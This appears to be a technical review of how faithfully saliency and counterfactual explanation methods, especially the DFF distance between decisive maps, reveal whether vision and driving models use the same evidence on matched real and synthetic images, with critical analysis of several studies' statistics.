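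Wen and colleagues (May 2026) compared vision-language models with people using a score called Counterfactual Semantic Saliency. They removed three to six objects, one at a time, from each of 307 photographs, and used a language model to convert each one-sentence description of a photograph into a list of numbers. An object's score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between descriptions of the photograph with and without that object.

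Two groups of people agreed on the most important object in 73 per cent of the scenes. The models agreed with people in 57 to 65 per cent. The more a model's reliance on object size exceeded people's, the less often it tended to agree with them (a correlation of −0.61 across the 19 models). This fits the earlier finding that models give size too much weight, but it doesn't show that size causes the disagreement, because models that differ in their reliance on size probably differ in other ways too.

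When a fishing rod was removed from one scene, people no longer recognised the fishing equipment and took it for rubbish. In such cases, models could often infer the missing object from its surroundings, and some described it as if it were still there. A low score for an object can therefore mean that the model had enough other evidence, not that it ignored the object.

For one of the models, Wen and colleagues also compared their scores with three kinds of heatmap based on attention or gradients. The rank correlations were between −0.24 and −0.34, so removing the objects that the heatmaps highlighted tended to have slightly less effect. This is a reason to test a labelled map by removing the objects it marks, even though these heatmaps are not decisive maps.

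The harbour-seal study tests removal and its opposite on the same images. Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, examined a network that detects seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska. They used the 44 test images in which it found at least one seal with sufficient confidence, and made three kinds of edit with Stable Diffusion:

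| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace the seals with ice or water | No seal detected in 36 of 44 images |
| Keep the seals and replace the background | Detection lost in 42 of 660 images |
| Replace the seals with boats | 10 of the 20 convincing boats still detected as seals |

Together, the first two results show that the detector usually needs the seal and that the seal is usually enough, even in front of an office or a city. The detector did worse on backgrounds with a similar texture, and on beaches it missed the seals in 31.8 per cent of the images.

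The boats are harder to interpret. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues suggest that the detector confuses the textures and contours of boats and seals. But they generated each boat inside a seal-shaped mask, so the edit may have preserved the shape that the detector uses. In one case, two edits that looked alike led to no detection in one image and a detection with a confidence of 0.45 in the other. In some images, removing one seal raised the detector's confidence in its neighbour.

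### The same removal in both images of a pair

An analyst could compare two domains by removing the same object from both images of a matched pair. The analyst would mask the object in each image, enlarge both masks by the same margin, fill them with the same infiller, and record the change in the model's output for each image. The table shows invented results for the steering model.

| Removed from both images | Change on photograph | Change on rendering | Difference |
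|---|---|---|---|
| Lane edges | 4.0° | 0.2° | −3.8° |
| Parked car | 0.5° | 0.6° | +0.1° |
| Traffic sign | 0.1° | 1.5° | +1.4° |

The engineer now knows which objects account for the difference, measured in degrees. Each mask follows its object, so a car slightly out of place in the rendering causes little trouble, and a small sign's effect isn't averaged with that of its surroundings. The method also needs no mask search, so 15 objects take 30 infills per image pair, whereas FIDO's 300 rounds would take at least 600. Placebo patches are still necessary, because an infiller that works worse on renderings would distort these differences too.

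Object removal can't test evidence that isn't an object, so the list would omit the texture of rendered asphalt, the sharpness of a shadow and the outline of the buildings against the sky. Terrain, wall and sky had the largest increases for steering in the October study, but they can't be cut out of a street like a parked car. Wen and colleagues excluded background such as sky and ground, along with any mask that covered more than 30 per cent of the image, because removing such large regions tends to disrupt the whole scene. The analyst could instead use background replacement, as in the seal study, and paste the rendering's sky into the photograph. If the steering angle changes, the model is sensitive to the difference between the two skies.

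Removing one object at a time also misses objects that can substitute for one another, like the lane edges and the kerb in the earlier example. Panda and colleagues mention a person on a crossing and two red lights, each of which indicates that the car should stop. Testing every pair of 15 objects takes 105 removals per image, and testing every combination takes 32,767. Removing all objects of one class together, such as both red lights, requires fewer removals but would still miss the combination of lights and pedestrian.

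Such redundancy can differ between the two domains. Suppose both red lights are visible in the photograph, but one is too dim to recognise in the rendering. Removing the brighter light then changes the output only in the rendering. The engineer might conclude that the model depends more on traffic lights in the simulator, when the difference arises because the simulator rendered one of them too dimly.

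## Does the measure respond when the model really changes its evidence?

Unlike object removal, DFF gives only a distance between two maps. That distance is useful if it rises when the model switches to different evidence and stays low otherwise.

The driving studies argue that DFF must capture something outputs miss, partly because it correlates only weakly with output agreement. But noise in DFF could also make the correlation weak. If DFF were a random number, the correlation would be about zero. If DFF is only partly noise, the true correlation is multiplied by the square root of the share of DFF's variance that isn't noise. Suppose the true correlation is −0.8 and noise makes up 90 per cent of the variance. The observed correlation would be −0.8 × √0.1, or about −0.25, even though output agreement would be a good guide to the evidence.

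In *Mechanism Parity*, Safaei and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of correlation doesn't show that DFF responds to a real change. To test whether it does, they needed a case in which they already knew what the model relied on.

### Earlier tests of saliency maps

Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter to a network, raised the same problem years earlier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and checked whether the maps changed. The paper also compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on shuffled ones. Plain gradient maps changed substantially in both tests. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients, stayed almost the same when the weights were random. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

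Neither test can show that a map marks the right place. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, therefore trained networks to follow known rules. Their images contained a letter and two white boxes, and a rule might be to answer 1 only if both boxes were present. They confirmed that each network followed its rule on unseen images with different combinations of objects. Then they measured how much of each saliency map fell on the objects the network used, and counted more than half as a success.

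Most methods succeeded on average when the network used one object, but most fell below half when it used several. When the backgrounds were photographs of baseball stadiums, every method was far below half on its worst group of images, even when the network used one object. None of the methods was a mask-and-infill search.

### A steering model that reads a patch

The control in *Mechanism Parity* also trains models to follow a known rule. Safaei and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the steering model on images with a small patch in the top left, covering 4.9 per cent of the frame. For one copy, the patch's brightness encoded the steering angle, and the road was unrelated to the angle. For the other, the patch carried no information, so the copy had to keep using the road.

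They then checked what the copies had learned. The patch-reading copy's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with the encoded angle. Its output had a standard deviation of only 0.011 when the road changed and the patch stayed the same. The road-reading copy's predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with the original model's.

The researchers took 60 held-out frames and set each patch to encode the original model's prediction, so the patch-reading copy could give roughly the original's answer without using the road. They ran the pixel-perturbation explainer on all three models. In the table, a patch share of 1 means the patch holds as much of the decisive map as expected by chance for its area.

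| Model | Patch share relative to chance | Share of the whole map | Output agreement with original | DFF from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 4% | – | – |
| Road-reading copy | 0.7 | 3% | 0.66 | 0.00023 |
| Patch-reading copy | 3.5 | 17% | 0.66 | 0.00049 |

The 95 per cent interval for the 3.5 is 3.2 to 3.8. On all 60 frames, the patch-reading copy's map had more than twice as much on the patch as the road-reading copy's. The patch-reading copy's DFF from the original was 2.1 times that of the road-reading copy. DFF therefore distinguished the two copies, which output agreement could not do.

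However, the control compares two models on the same images, whereas DFF normally compares one model's maps of two different images. Misaligned objects and differences in texture or edge sharpness can distort the comparison of a matched pair, and none of these was present in the control. A measure could therefore pass the control and still register a change in rendering as a change in evidence.

The control also validates only the pixel-perturbation explainer. A mask-and-infill search could fail on the same patch, for example if the mask left the patch's edge visible and the infiller rebuilt the rest from it. *Quantifying Fidelity* reports no planted-cue test of its explainer, and it mentions weight randomisation but gives no result for it.

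The two copies were equally far from the original on average, but neither reproduced its angles closely. An agreement of 0.66 corresponds to a difference of about 0.08 radians, or nearly five degrees, and falls just short of the 0.7 that *Quantifying Fidelity* requires.

Even for the patch-reading copy, which relied almost entirely on the patch, about 83 per cent of the map lay outside it. The map would fail the standard of Kim and colleagues, which requires more than half to lie inside. One possible reason is Adam, the optimiser that adjusts the pixels. Adam scales each pixel's step by its recent gradients, so a pixel with almost no influence on the angle can at first move as far as one with a large influence. The penalty on the size of the change may not undo all of that movement before the search ends.

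This diffuse background may also help explain why the road-reading copy had a DFF of 0.00023 from the original, although both used the road. The baseline generator's average steering DFF was similar, at 0.000238. The comparison is rough because fine-tuning changed the copy and the images differ, but it suggests that a DFF of this size needn't mean the model has switched to different evidence.

The patch was also an easy target. It covered about 160 times as much of the frame as the distant 12-by-12-pixel traffic sign in the earlier pooling example, and it lay where road evidence rarely falls. The researchers say this position partly explains the road-reading copy's low share of 0.7. They leave other positions, such as on the road itself, for future work.

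### Two attempts that failed

The construction did not carry over to YOLOP's drivable-area and lane-line outputs, because a single brightness value can encode a steering angle but not the outline of a road. So for these two outputs, the evidence that DFF responds to a real change comes from weaker checks.

Safaei and colleagues also planted shortcuts in the synthetic images, a test closer to how an engineer would use DFF. They replaced the full counterfactual search with a simpler surrogate based on pixel gradients. Neither DFF nor C-DFF, the version that groups evidence by scene class, responded significantly.

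The researchers attribute the flat response to the surrogate, because the full search optimises a different objective. This is plausible, but they haven't repeated the probe with the full search, so DFF may be insensitive to such shortcuts. The models may also never have relied on the shortcuts, in which case a flat response would be correct. This ambiguity didn't arise with the patch-reading copy, because the researchers had trained it to use the patch and checked that it did.

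### Stronger cues and random weights

In a separate check, Safaei and colleagues added a local cue to synthetic images, increased its strength in steps, and computed DFF between the maps of the clean and altered images. DFF rose at every step for all three frozen models, in line with the change in output.

This dose-response test rules out a measure that never reacts to the image, but it doesn't show that the reaction depends on the model's use of the cue. As the researchers acknowledge, any change to an image can alter its map, and the test has no placebo.

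They also applied Adebayo and colleagues' weight test, randomising each model from its output layer inwards and recomputing the decisive maps. For steering, the rank correlation with the original map fell from 1 to a low of 0.44 partway through, then rose to 0.56 once all weights were random. A network that had learned nothing therefore still ranked the image's regions similarly to the trained one. For the two YOLOP outputs, the randomised maps became nearly constant, so the rank correlation was undefined. Those maps clearly depend on the weights, but the test can't measure how much.

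Safaei and colleagues attribute the remaining 0.56 to the geometry of the image, which gradient-based explanations are known to pick up. Part of it may also come from how they build the map. Adebayo and colleagues found that the rank correlation for some maps stayed high after randomisation when the maps used absolute values, but fell to about zero when the maps kept the signs. Decisive maps also discard the sign, so recording whether the search brightened or darkened each region would show how much of the 0.56 comes from discarding it.

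When only the upper layers are randomised, the maps from before and after should be somewhat similar. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that if the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no network built on top of them can. A faithful map will therefore leave the lake dark both times. This argument doesn't apply at full randomisation, because no trained lower layers remain.

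The 0.56 more likely comes from the network's architecture, since convolutional layers react to edges even with random weights. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives some support for this, as its maps from a fully randomised network still did slightly better than random noise at finding pixels whose deletion lowered the classifier's score.

A lower correlation wouldn't have proved that the decisive maps were good, either. Binder and colleagues show that maps of pure noise score extremely well on such tests, because noise doesn't correlate with anything.

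If image geometry affects the maps, it can make DFF too low or too high for a matched pair. A photograph and its clone share most of their outlines, so their maps will partly agree whatever the model relies on, which lowers DFF. If the renderer draws those outlines more sharply or leaves some out, the maps will differ for reasons unrelated to what the model has learned, which raises DFF.

### Would another explainer rank the pairs the same way?

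Explainers often disagree about the same model and image. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper, 2024) compared maps from a range of explainers on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The average correlation between maps was 0.48 for ResNet-50 and 0.22 for ConvNeXt-tiny.

Safaei and colleagues compared distances rather than maps. They paired each of 60 photographs from Virtual KITTI scenes 18 and 20 with ten generated images, then computed the distance for all 600 pairs twice, once with their own explainer and once with plain gradient saliency. The table gives the rank correlation between the two sets of distances and the result of the planted-cue control.

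| Frozen model | Rank correlation between explainers | Planted-cue control |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOP, drivable area | 0.874 | Construction did not transfer |
| Steering | 0.128 | DFF responded |
| YOLOP, lane lines | 0.109 | Construction did not transfer |

No model has both a stable ranking and support from a test with a known answer. The steering model has the planted-cue result, but switching to gradient saliency gives an almost unrelated ranking of its pairs. The drivable-area model has a stable ranking, but no test with a known answer shows that the ranking is right.

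The two explainers agree closely on the drivable area, but they are also less independent than they look because both use gradients from the same network. DFF for this output mostly reflects magnitude, so both explainers may be measuring how easily the output changes rather than locating the same evidence.

Low agreement doesn't show which explainer is wrong. Gradient saliency can miss evidence where the model's response has levelled off, and in the October study the steering search often ended far from its target. Safaei and colleagues conclude that DFF is suitable for screening a population of images, not for giving each generator a precise score.

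### A planted cue in one domain

The researchers leave for future work a test with a shortcut in the synthetic image, a placebo and their full search. DFF based on mask-and-infill needs its own version, with one frozen model that is known to use different evidence in the two domains. For steering, it could work as follows:

1. Fine-tune a network on both photographs and renderings. In the photographs, the angle follows the road. In the renderings, a patch in one upper corner encodes the angle, and the road has no relation to it.
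2. Give every image a placebo patch of the same size in the opposite corner, with random brightness.
3. Fine-tune a comparison network on similar images in which the angle always follows the road and the corner patch in the renderings is random too.
4. Change the road, the cue and the placebo separately in each domain to confirm what each network uses.
5. On held-out matched pairs, set the cue to encode the angle that the network outputs for the photograph, so that the two outputs agree.
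6. Explain both images by mask-and-infill with several seeds, and compute DFF.

When the infiller removes the cue, the network might use the road instead, which gives the same angle. The deletion search would then find no effect and leave the cue unmarked. To prevent this, the training set should include renderings without the cue and with shuffled angles, so that the network learns to output roughly the average angle when the cue is missing. The test pairs should show bends, because the average angle would be nearly correct on a straight road. The analyst should also check that the infill leaves no trace of the patch.

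Repeating the procedure with the cue in the photographs would show whether the infiller treats the two domains differently.

| Cue patch | Network | Evidence in photograph | Evidence in rendering | Expected DFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In renderings only | Trained to use it | Road | Patch | High |
| In renderings only | Trained to ignore it | Road | Road | Low |
| In photographs only | Trained to use it | Patch | Road | High |

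If DFF were also high for the network that ignores the cue, the distance would come from the patch's appearance or its infill. If DFF were high when the cue was in the renderings but low when it was in the photographs, the explainer would probably be working better in one domain than in the other. Within each map, the cue should hold far more evidence than the placebo, and swapping their corners would rule out an effect of position.

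The analyst could then shrink the patch from 4.9 per cent of the frame to find the smallest size at which DFF still separates the network that uses it from the one that ignores it. That size would show whether DFF could detect a change in evidence as small as a distant traffic sign.

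## What have studies of matched real and synthetic images found?

Three papers have applied DFF to matched pairs of photographs and synthetic images. All three come from one research group at the University of Warwick and use the same pair of datasets, KITTI and Virtual KITTI 2, so they don't independently confirm one another. Their most consistent result is that similar outputs on the two images are weak evidence that the decisive maps are similar. Another result, that tuning an image generator can lower DFF, appeared in the December 2025 paper but not in the November 2026 paper.

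### Output agreement and DFF in the first study

In *Quantifying Fidelity*, Safaei and colleagues ran a mask-and-infill explainer on 2,126 photographs and their game-engine clones. For each of the three frozen models, they calculated the rank correlation between output agreement and DFF, the distance between the explainer's maps for the two images, on the held-out pairs. If similar outputs always came from similar evidence, the correlation would be strongly negative, because high agreement would go with a small distance.

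| Frozen model | Correlation | 95% interval | Independent pairs implied by the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | −0.208 | −0.40 to −0.01 | 101 |
| YOLOP, drivable area | −0.088 | −0.28 to 0.11 | 101 |
| YOLOP, lane lines | 0.133 | −0.08 to 0.33 | 91 |

All three correlations are weak, and only the interval for steering excludes zero. Safaei and colleagues conclude that DFF contains information that the outputs do not, although noise in the maps would also weaken the correlation.

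The last column assumes that the interval extends 1.96/√n on either side of the estimate, a standard approximation for weak correlations. The steering interval extends 0.195 on either side, so n is (1.96 / 0.195)², or about 101. With 425 independent pairs, the interval would extend only 0.095 on either side, from −0.30 to −0.11.

The paper doesn't explain the intervals' extra width. The researchers may have used a sample of about 100 pairs, or resampled neighbouring frames in groups because these share much of the same information. If they used a sample and treated its frames as independent, the intervals are probably still too narrow, and a correct interval for steering could easily include zero.

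### Frames of one video on both sides of the split

The 425 held-out pairs can't consist of whole scenes, although the paper's mention of a split by scene suggests they do. The five KITTI recordings have 447, 233, 270, 339 and 837 frames, which add up to exactly 2,126. (The documentation of the *vkitti3D dataset*, a set of point clouds made from Virtual KITTI, likewise numbers the second scene's frames from 0 to 232.) No recording has 425 frames, and the two shortest together have 503.

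Taking a fifth of each recording, rounded to the nearest frame, gives 89 + 47 + 54 + 68 + 167 = 425. The researchers therefore probably split each video between the calibration and held-out sets, so both contain frames from the same drive. If they picked the frames at random, about 96 per cent of the held-out frames have an immediate neighbour in the calibration set (1 − 0.2²). Holding out the last fifth of each video would do less harm, but the car would often still be on the same road among the same vehicles.

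This overlap doesn't undermine the correlations, because computing them required no fitting to the calibration pairs. It matters more for the paper's other main result, which depends on a network trained on those pairs.

### Calibrating an image generator

Calibrating a generator means adjusting its settings so that the frozen model responds to generated images more like it responds to photographs. The first study uses a diffusion model with ControlNet, an add-on that makes generated images follow a given layout.

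A small network, the calibrator, takes the initial synthetic image and a scene description. It returns settings such as how strictly the new image follows the layout, how strongly it follows the text prompt, and how much contrast, brightness and blur to apply. Its training loss sums the difference in appearance from the photograph, the difference in the frozen model's outputs, and DFF. Once trained, the calibrator needs no photograph, so engineers could use it on scenes that exist only in the simulator.

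Safaei and colleagues do not explain how the output and DFF terms could train the generator's continuous settings, such as contrast and blur. They write that no gradients pass through the frozen model, but these two terms depend on the generator's settings only through that model, so ordinary gradient descent could not use them to adjust the settings. Evolution strategies, which try many candidates and favour those with a low loss, avoid this problem, but the paper uses them only to choose the generator's random seed. Unless the code estimates the missing gradients in some other way, only the appearance term could train the continuous settings.

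The table shows the average changes on the held-out pairs. The appearance score and output agreement both have a maximum of 1, and higher is better.

| Frozen model | Change in DFF | Size relative to the 95th-percentile threshold | Change in appearance score | Change in output agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | −0.064 | 74% | +0.208 | +0.178 |
| YOLOP, drivable area | −0.025 | 3.6% | +0.187 | +0.208 |
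| YOLOP, lane lines | −0.008 | 1.1% | +0.165 | +0.319 |

DFF fell for every model, but the paper gives no intervals for these changes. The two YOLOP reductions are small enough that variation between seeds might explain them.

The table compares the full objective with no calibration, so even a reliable reduction could come entirely from the appearance and output terms rather than the DFF term. Training the same calibrator without the DFF term would settle this. The uncalibrated images also seem to be the original game-engine clones, so part of the reduction may come from running them through a diffusion model, whatever its settings.

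The steering figure is hard to reconcile with the study's thresholds. DFF can't be negative, so it must have averaged at least 0.064 beforehand to drop by an average of 0.064. Yet on the calibration pairs, 0.064 is the 90th percentile and 0.087 is the 95th. If the pairs below the 90th percentile averaged 0.03, the highest 5% would have to average about 0.65, and calibration would have to reduce DFF to zero on every pair. The held-out pairs could have much higher DFF than the calibration pairs, but this is unlikely if both contain frames from the same videos. The two sets of figures may instead come from different synthetic images or different scalings of the maps.

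Average output agreement on lane lines rose by 0.319 after calibration, so it can't have been more than 0.681 beforehand, which is below the study's cut-off of 0.7. For lane lines, at least, the typical pair before calibration was not one in which matching outputs relied on different evidence.

### One pair from the highway scene

The paper presents one matched pair in detail, frame 750 of the highway scene, as a pilot test. The output loss is 1 minus the overlap between the two predicted regions for YOLOP, and the squared difference between the two angles for steering.

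| Frozen model | Calibration | Output loss | DFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | None | 0.0006 | 0.361 |
| Steering | Outputs only | 0.3908 | 0.278 |
| Steering | Full objective | 0.0028 | 0.229 |
| YOLOP, drivable area | None | 0.0172 | 0.541 |
| YOLOP, drivable area | Outputs only | 0.0044 | 0.630 |
| YOLOP, drivable area | Full objective | 0.0044 | 0.577 |
| YOLOP, lane lines | None | 0.0019 | 0.712 |
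| YOLOP, lane lines | Outputs only | 0.0011 | 0.630 |
| YOLOP, lane lines | Full objective | 0.0013 | 0.635 |

Safaei and colleagues consider the drivable area the clearest case of the failure that DFF should reveal. Calibrating for outputs alone cut the output loss by 74 per cent but raised DFF by 16 per cent. The output improvement was small in absolute terms, since the overlap between the two regions only rose from 98.3 to 99.6 per cent. The rise in DFF may be real, but it comes from a single pair without repeated runs, so it could also be a difference between seeds.

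The full objective also raised DFF for the drivable area, from 0.541 to 0.577. This was the lowest DFF for this model only among the calibrated images, though the paper claims it without that limit. For lane lines, calibrating for outputs alone gave a slightly lower DFF than the full objective.

Two of the steering results are odd. The uncalibrated DFF of 0.361 is more than four times the 95th-percentile threshold of 0.087, so either this pair is very unusual or the pilot used different explainer settings from the main study. Calibrating for outputs alone also made the output loss about 650 times worse. If the angles are in radians, as elsewhere in the paper, the difference grew from about 1.4 to 36 degrees. This looks more like a failed optimisation than overfitting to perceptual similarity, which the researchers blame, because by their definition this version optimised only the outputs.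 That makes it a poor baseline for judging the full objective.

### The November study

For *Mechanism Parity*, Safaei and colleagues retrained ten diffusion generators and used the pixel-perturbation explainer. They trained the baseline generator only to reproduce its target images and added further training terms for the other nine. Three of these were guided by output agreement, three by DFF and three by concepts (C-DFF), with one generator in each group for each of the three frozen models.

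Each generator takes a coloured map of the object classes in a virtual scene and produces an image meant to match the game engine's Virtual KITTI rendering, not a photograph. The researchers then compare the frozen model's output and decisive map on the generated image with those on the KITTI photograph.

The main test uses 96 photographs: 54 from scene 1, 22 from scene 2 and 20 from scene 6. The pair-clustered intervals in the table again come from resampling photographs, each with its ten generated partners. The researchers repeated the test on 60 pairs from scenes 18 and 20, which were not in the generators' training data.

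| Frozen model | 96 pairs | 95% interval | Without three failed generators | 60 pairs from held-out scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.22 | 0.10 to 0.34 | 0.29 | −0.072 |
| YOLOP, drivable area | −0.14 | −0.26 to −0.01 | −0.07 | −0.051 |
| YOLOP, lane lines | −0.09 | −0.19 to 0.02 | −0.06 | −0.019 |

These correlations between output agreement and DFF are again weak. For steering, better agreement goes with less similar evidence, whereas in the first study it went with slightly more similar evidence. This association almost disappears on the held-out scenes.

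The steering correlation might reflect differences between videos. If one video had both high output agreement and high DFF, pooling it with the others would produce a positive correlation even if none existed within any video. Calculating the correlation separately for each scene would test this. The pair-clustered intervals don't account for which video a photograph comes from, so they don't rule this out.

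Safaei and colleagues repeated the held-out test with gradient saliency. The correlations were −0.054 for steering, −0.117 for the drivable area and −0.294 for lane lines. No explainer or set of scenes produced a strong relationship, so output agreement is a poor substitute for comparing maps. But the lane-line result suggests that its strength depends partly on the explainer.

Appearance was more informative in one case, the drivable area on the held-out scenes. There, the correlation between DFF and an image's structural similarity to its target rendering was −0.405, so images closer to the rendering tended to have evidence more similar to the photograph's. The three failed generators may account for some of this correlation, because their images resemble their targets far less than the other generators' images do.

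### Good appearance and outputs with shifted evidence

To find cases that ordinary checks would miss, Safaei and colleagues ranked every image once by appearance and output agreement combined, and once by how much its evidence differed, using the worse of its DFF and C-DFF ranks. Ten images for each of 96 photographs, tested on three models, give 2,880 cases. In 426 of them (14.8 per cent), the image ranked well on appearance and outputs but badly on evidence. Of these, 163 were for steering, 116 for the drivable area and 147 for lane lines.

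Many such cases would occur even if the two rankings were unrelated. When the researchers shuffled one ranking against the other, an average of 13.5 per cent of the 2,880 cases, or about 389, met the rule. The real data contain only about 37 more.

The researchers call this excess small but significant because the observed 14.8 per cent is above the range of 12.6 to 14.3 per cent that contained 95 per cent of the shuffles. However, the shuffling seems to treat all 2,880 cases as independent, and they rejected an earlier permutation test of the correlations for that reason. If, at the extreme, the ten images of a scene counted as one observation, the range would be about √10 times as wide, from 10.8 to 16.2 per cent, and would include the observed value.

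The individual cases may still be real even though there is no clear excess. If appearance and outputs reliably indicated similar evidence, far fewer than 13.5 per cent of cases would meet the rule. The count therefore supports the same conclusion as the weak correlations, but it doesn't show that shifted evidence is especially common among images that look good.

"Good" is also relative to the other images in the benchmark. Average output agreement was 0.32 for steering, 0.45 for the drivable area and 0.12 for lane lines. A steering agreement of 0.32 corresponds to a difference of about 13 degrees, which an engineer would notice without a decisive map. One example per model illustrates the rule. The steering and drivable-area examples have agreements of 0.94 and 0.83, so their outputs are close. The lane-line example has an agreement of only 0.20, but it still qualifies as good because most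 of the others have lower agreement.

The appearance ranking measures similarity to the Virtual KITTI rendering, so an image can rank well and still differ from the photograph in every way the game engine's rendering does.

The three failed generators show why engineers shouldn't rely on any single measure. The researchers had aimed all three at the steering model, and an audit of 36 of their images flagged every one as a scene failure. Yet one had the highest average drivable-area agreement of all ten generators, at 0.583 against 0.384 for the baseline, and another had the lowest average C-DFF for lane lines.

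### Why the calibration gain may have disappeared

The table gives the average DFF for each frozen model, multiplied by 10,000. Each guided column uses the generator aimed at that model.

| Frozen model | Baseline | Guided by outputs | Guided by DFF | Guided by concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 2.38 | 3.64 | 3.36 | 3.36 |
| YOLOP, drivable area | 1.50 | 1.49 | 1.56 | 1.43 |
| YOLOP, lane lines | 0.127 | 0.133 | 0.137 | 0.134 |

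None of the three DFF-guided generators had a lower average DFF than the baseline on the model it was aimed at. For steering, the average was 41 per cent higher than the baseline's. The concept-guided generator did slightly better than the baseline on the drivable area, but no guided generator was significantly better after correcting for multiple tests.

The test could have missed a small gain. Safaei and colleagues express each effect as the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes across pairs. The most favourable effect was a reduction of 0.11, and the intervals extended up to about 0.25 on either side. Detecting an effect of that size with 80 per cent probability would take (2.8 / 0.11)², or about 650, independent pairs. They therefore describe the result as a null at limited power, not as proof that calibration has no effect.

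The November study offers two explanations for why its results differ from the first study's. First, it retrained all of ControlNet's weights, which may be too hard to steer with a signal from decisive maps, whereas the earlier calibrator adjusted only a few settings. Second, its evaluation was stricter, using 96 pairs with identical dimensions instead of the larger 80/20 split. The study proposes testing the old calibrator under the new protocol to separate these explanations.

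That experiment would still not account for the change of explainer. A generator could bring the December masks closer together without doing the same for the November maps of brightness changes. The researchers could check this without retraining by running both explainers on the calibrated and uncalibrated images from the first study.

The training objective also changed. In December, the appearance, output and DFF terms all pulled each image towards the photograph. In November, the appearance term pulled each image towards the Virtual KITTI rendering, while the other terms pulled the model's response towards the photograph. If these aims conflict, a generator that reproduces the rendering well can't fully match the photograph's evidence.

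The DFF signal used in training also differed from the final measurement. To save computation, training used a shorter search that aimed to reverse the sign of the output, a larger change than the 0.1 used in evaluation. A generator could therefore reduce the distance it was trained on without reducing the distance the researchers reported.

The first study's gain may also have been smaller than it appeared, given the overlapping videos and missing intervals. The November result is better evidence about the generators it used, but the studies differ in too many ways for either to refute the other.

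### How closely the clones match

These studies depend on the virtual scenes. In *Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis* (2016), Gaidon, Wang and colleagues describe building the original five. They calculated the cars' positions from KITTI's measurements but placed trees, buildings and secondary roads by hand, which took about one person-day per scene. For Virtual KITTI 2, Cabon and colleagues improved the lighting and materials but did not change the geometry.

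Buildings and trees are therefore probably aligned less exactly than cars, which can inflate DFF. The November generators have the same problem because they take their layout from the virtual scene, and matching the image dimensions doesn't fix it.

The scenes also differ in how much variety they add to a sample. The camera in scene 6 is stationary at an intersection, so its 20 photographs in the November study share one background. Only the traffic and the light can vary much between them.

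How closely the clones match the real images also varies by scene. Cabon and colleagues ran a network that estimates depth from a single image. Its average error in scene 1 was 4.13 on the real images and 4.18 on the clones, but in scene 2 it was 2.90 and 6.95. The older, less realistic version of Virtual KITTI had an error of 5.10 in scene 2, so better graphics widened the gap there. A DFF result from one scene may not hold in the next, let alone in another simulator. Safaei and colleagues leave testing on a dataset outside Virtual KITTI to future work.

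### Robot navigation and comparisons inside a simulator

*Sim2RealViz*, an earlier tool for robot navigation, also compares heatmaps on matched images. Its test case is a network that estimates a robot's position and orientation from a colour and depth image. The network learns in a simulated office built from a 3D scan, then runs on a real robot in the same building. A laser scanner records the robot's true position, so the simulator can render the view from the same spot.

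One of the tool's heatmaps comes close to mask-and-infill. To make it, the tool replaces a patch of the real image with the same patch of the simulated one and records whether the position estimate improves. If it does, the difference between the two patches was harming the estimate. The replacement comes from the partner image, so the method needs no infiller, although a misaligned pair or a visible seam could still distort the result. The method also measures something different from DFF, because a region can be decisive in both images even if no difference between them in that region affects the output.

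Another heatmap, which measures distances between the network's internal features, led the researchers to a bicycle that was in the 3D scan but gone when the robot drove through. They removed objects from two such areas of the simulator and retrained the network, after which the differences were spread more evenly across the building. This shows how a map can help repair a simulator, but it isn't a clean test because the network had changed along with the scene. The tool also rescales its heatmap to the largest differences, so removing the two strongest areas would make the rest look more even anyway. The evidence consists of case studies, with no single distance between maps to compare with DFF.

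Comparing two conditions inside one simulator avoids misalignment altogether. In *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing*, Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues rendered everyday objects while changing one factor at a time, such as the viewing angle or an object in front. They counted how often a classifier that was right in an easy reference view stayed right after the change. Requiring a correct answer in the reference view keeps failures caused by the rendering itself from dominating the result. The method compares predictions but doesn't show which image regions they depend on.

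Virtual KITTI 2 would allow the same kind of comparison with decisive maps. Its sunset version shows the same cars, buildings and trees as the clone from the same camera positions, so a DFF between the two would contain no pairing error. An analyst could first see how a steering model's evidence changes with the light, then move on to photographs, where the light, rendering and alignment change at once.
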